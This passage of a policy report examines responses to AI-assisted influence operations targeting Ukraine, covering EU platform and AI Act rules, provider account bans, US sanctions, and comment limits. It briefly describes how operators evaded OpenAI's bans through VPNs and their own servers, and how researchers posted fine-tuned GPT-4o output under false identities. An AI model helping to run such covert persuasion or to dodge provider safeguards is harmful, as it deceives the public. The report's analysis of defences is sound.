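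Designating a platform would not necessarily stop propaganda from spreading on it. Vlahčević Lisinski (2026), in *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine*, writes that X must identify and block Storm-1516's propaganda because it is a designated platform. That overstates the law, which requires platforms to reduce risks but does not ban every false political story. Storm-1516's claims about France and Germany spread widely on X in 2025, well over a year after the strict rules began to apply to the platform.

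The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 over its paid verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to its public data. This fine was not for spreading propaganda either, but the part about researchers' access could still help against influence operations, since outside researchers discover many of them. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation, into X's AI model Grok and its recommendation system, and in July it accepted an action plan from the company. The November list shows no final decision on whether X does enough about manipulation.

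The law protects people in the EU. Ukraine is only a candidate for membership, so the law doesn't cover readers in Kyiv or residents under occupation. Vlahčević Lisinski describes a similar gap in the Western Balkans, where candidate countries don't have to apply the law and have little capacity to monitor AI-generated content.

### Bans by AI providers

An AI provider can uncover much more of an operation than it can stop by banning accounts. OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-written social media posts and uncovered a far larger operation. Besides copied research, the institute's website promoted a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and criticised Western countries. OpenAI's models had written neither the research nor the index reports. Closing the accounts took away a tool for writing posts and making logos, but OpenAI had no power over the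 website or the Telegram channels.

OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the operators gained access through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

Other operators, such as those behind Stop News and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, have carried on after a ban or a refusal. CopyCop's operators moved to their own server, so there is no account for a provider to ban. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

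Tuning through a provider leaves more evidence, but the evidence may look harmless. The Zurich team fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had changed people's minds on r/ChangeMyView. Anyone at OpenAI who inspected the training file would have seen mostly civil arguments about many subjects, which a developer might also use to build a debating tutor. The deception began only when the researchers posted the output under false identities.

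### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content was generated or manipulated by AI. The same rule applies to AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

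The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July gave companies until 2 December to add the marks to systems already on the market. For most existing chatbots, the marking duty was therefore only days old in early December, too new for anyone to have measured its effect. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, is meant to show companies how to comply. The drafts recommended combining techniques, such as signed metadata and invisible watermarks, because a single mark is easy to lose.

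The EU AI Act's requirement to mark AI-generated text will probably have little effect on covert comments, because most are too short to carry a clear watermark. The requirement covers open-source systems, but an operator in Moscow can ignore it with little risk. The Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrict an influence operation by a European army.

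### Sanctions and the closed American offices

In December 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation behind CopyCop, and its director. The sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from most dealings with them. They did not stop the network, which set up hundreds of websites in 2025. They may have made it more expensive to rent servers or pay people abroad, but no public comparison shows this.

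During 2025 the US government closed or cut back several offices that had worked on foreign influence:

- In February Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. She wanted to free its staff for more pressing work and to end what she described as a risk of political abuse.
- In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign information manipulation, the successor to its Global Engagement Center. He said that it cost more than $50 million a year and had helped to silence Americans.
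- In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. She called it redundant and said that the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech.

James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, called the closure of the State Department office a form of unilateral disarmament. Critics also said that these offices dealt with foreign governments' operations and that exposing a Russian front does not silence Americans. The two sides are partly arguing about different activities. An agency can publish evidence about who runs an account without asking a platform to remove anything, but the government's objection is stronger when officials also press companies about posts by Americans.

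No published measurement shows how the closures affected foreign operations. Counting newly exposed campaigns would not reliably measure the effect, since the count could fall because fewer people were looking. Vlahčević Lisinski notes that services have no obligations in the United States comparable to those in the Digital Services Act.

### Measures that work without detecting AI

Some defences make no attempt to find out whether a machine wrote a post. One is to limit how often new accounts can comment. Suppose an operator wants *N* comments a day, each account may post *L*, and an account lasts *d* days before the platform removes it. The operator then needs

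*N* / (*L* × *d*)

new accounts a day. Without a limit, a single account produced 1,391 comments in a day. With a limit of 20 comments and an average life of five days, the same output would require about 14 new accounts every day. Limits and removals therefore reinforce each other, but against a network with thousands of accounts they would raise costs more than they would prevent activity.

A limit like this would not have affected the Zurich accounts, because they posted so rarely. Forums can also require a minimum reputation before people may comment. The same accounts collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, according to *Can AI Change Your View?*. As a group, they would therefore have passed most such tests after their first weeks. Such rules also burden genuine newcomers, including a witness who joins a channel to describe an explosion.

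In November 2025, X began to show the country where an account is based, which targets false identities more directly. Users quickly found supposed American activists who seemed to be posting from other continents, though X acknowledged that some of the locations were wrong. The label could expose a careless operator who poses as an American, but operators can get around it with a VPN, just as users in Russia got around OpenAI's ban.

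In occupied Ukraine the label could mislead. Residents there now depend on Russian internet providers, so a resident of Enerhodar and an operator in St Petersburg might both appear to be in Russia. Residents who use a VPN to read Ukrainian news could appear to be abroad and look like impostors. More precise locations would solve this, but they could help the occupation authorities find critics.

Moderators know their community's habits, which a platform's software usually doesn't account for, and they can remove comments that remain after an account is gone. Even so, r/ChangeMyView's moderators missed the experiment there for months. On Telegram, moderation depends on who runs the channel. An administrator who supports the occupation has little reason to delete praise of it. Administrators can also close comments, which stops fake commenters but also keeps residents from commenting.

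Community tuning should be most useful to an operator in the hours after an attack. If the emergency services quickly publish what they know and what they are still checking, the operator has less uncertainty to exploit. However, officials may not have the facts yet, and details about where a missile landed can help the attacker aim the next one. A confident statement that turns out to be wrong would also make people less likely to believe later ones.

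No investigation of this war has measured whether faster official statements reduce belief in false accounts. A study could test this by comparing similar attacks that officials addressed early or late, and asking residents what they believed before and after each statement. This would be hardest in occupied areas, where local officials work for Russia and Ukrainian authorities struggle to reach residents.
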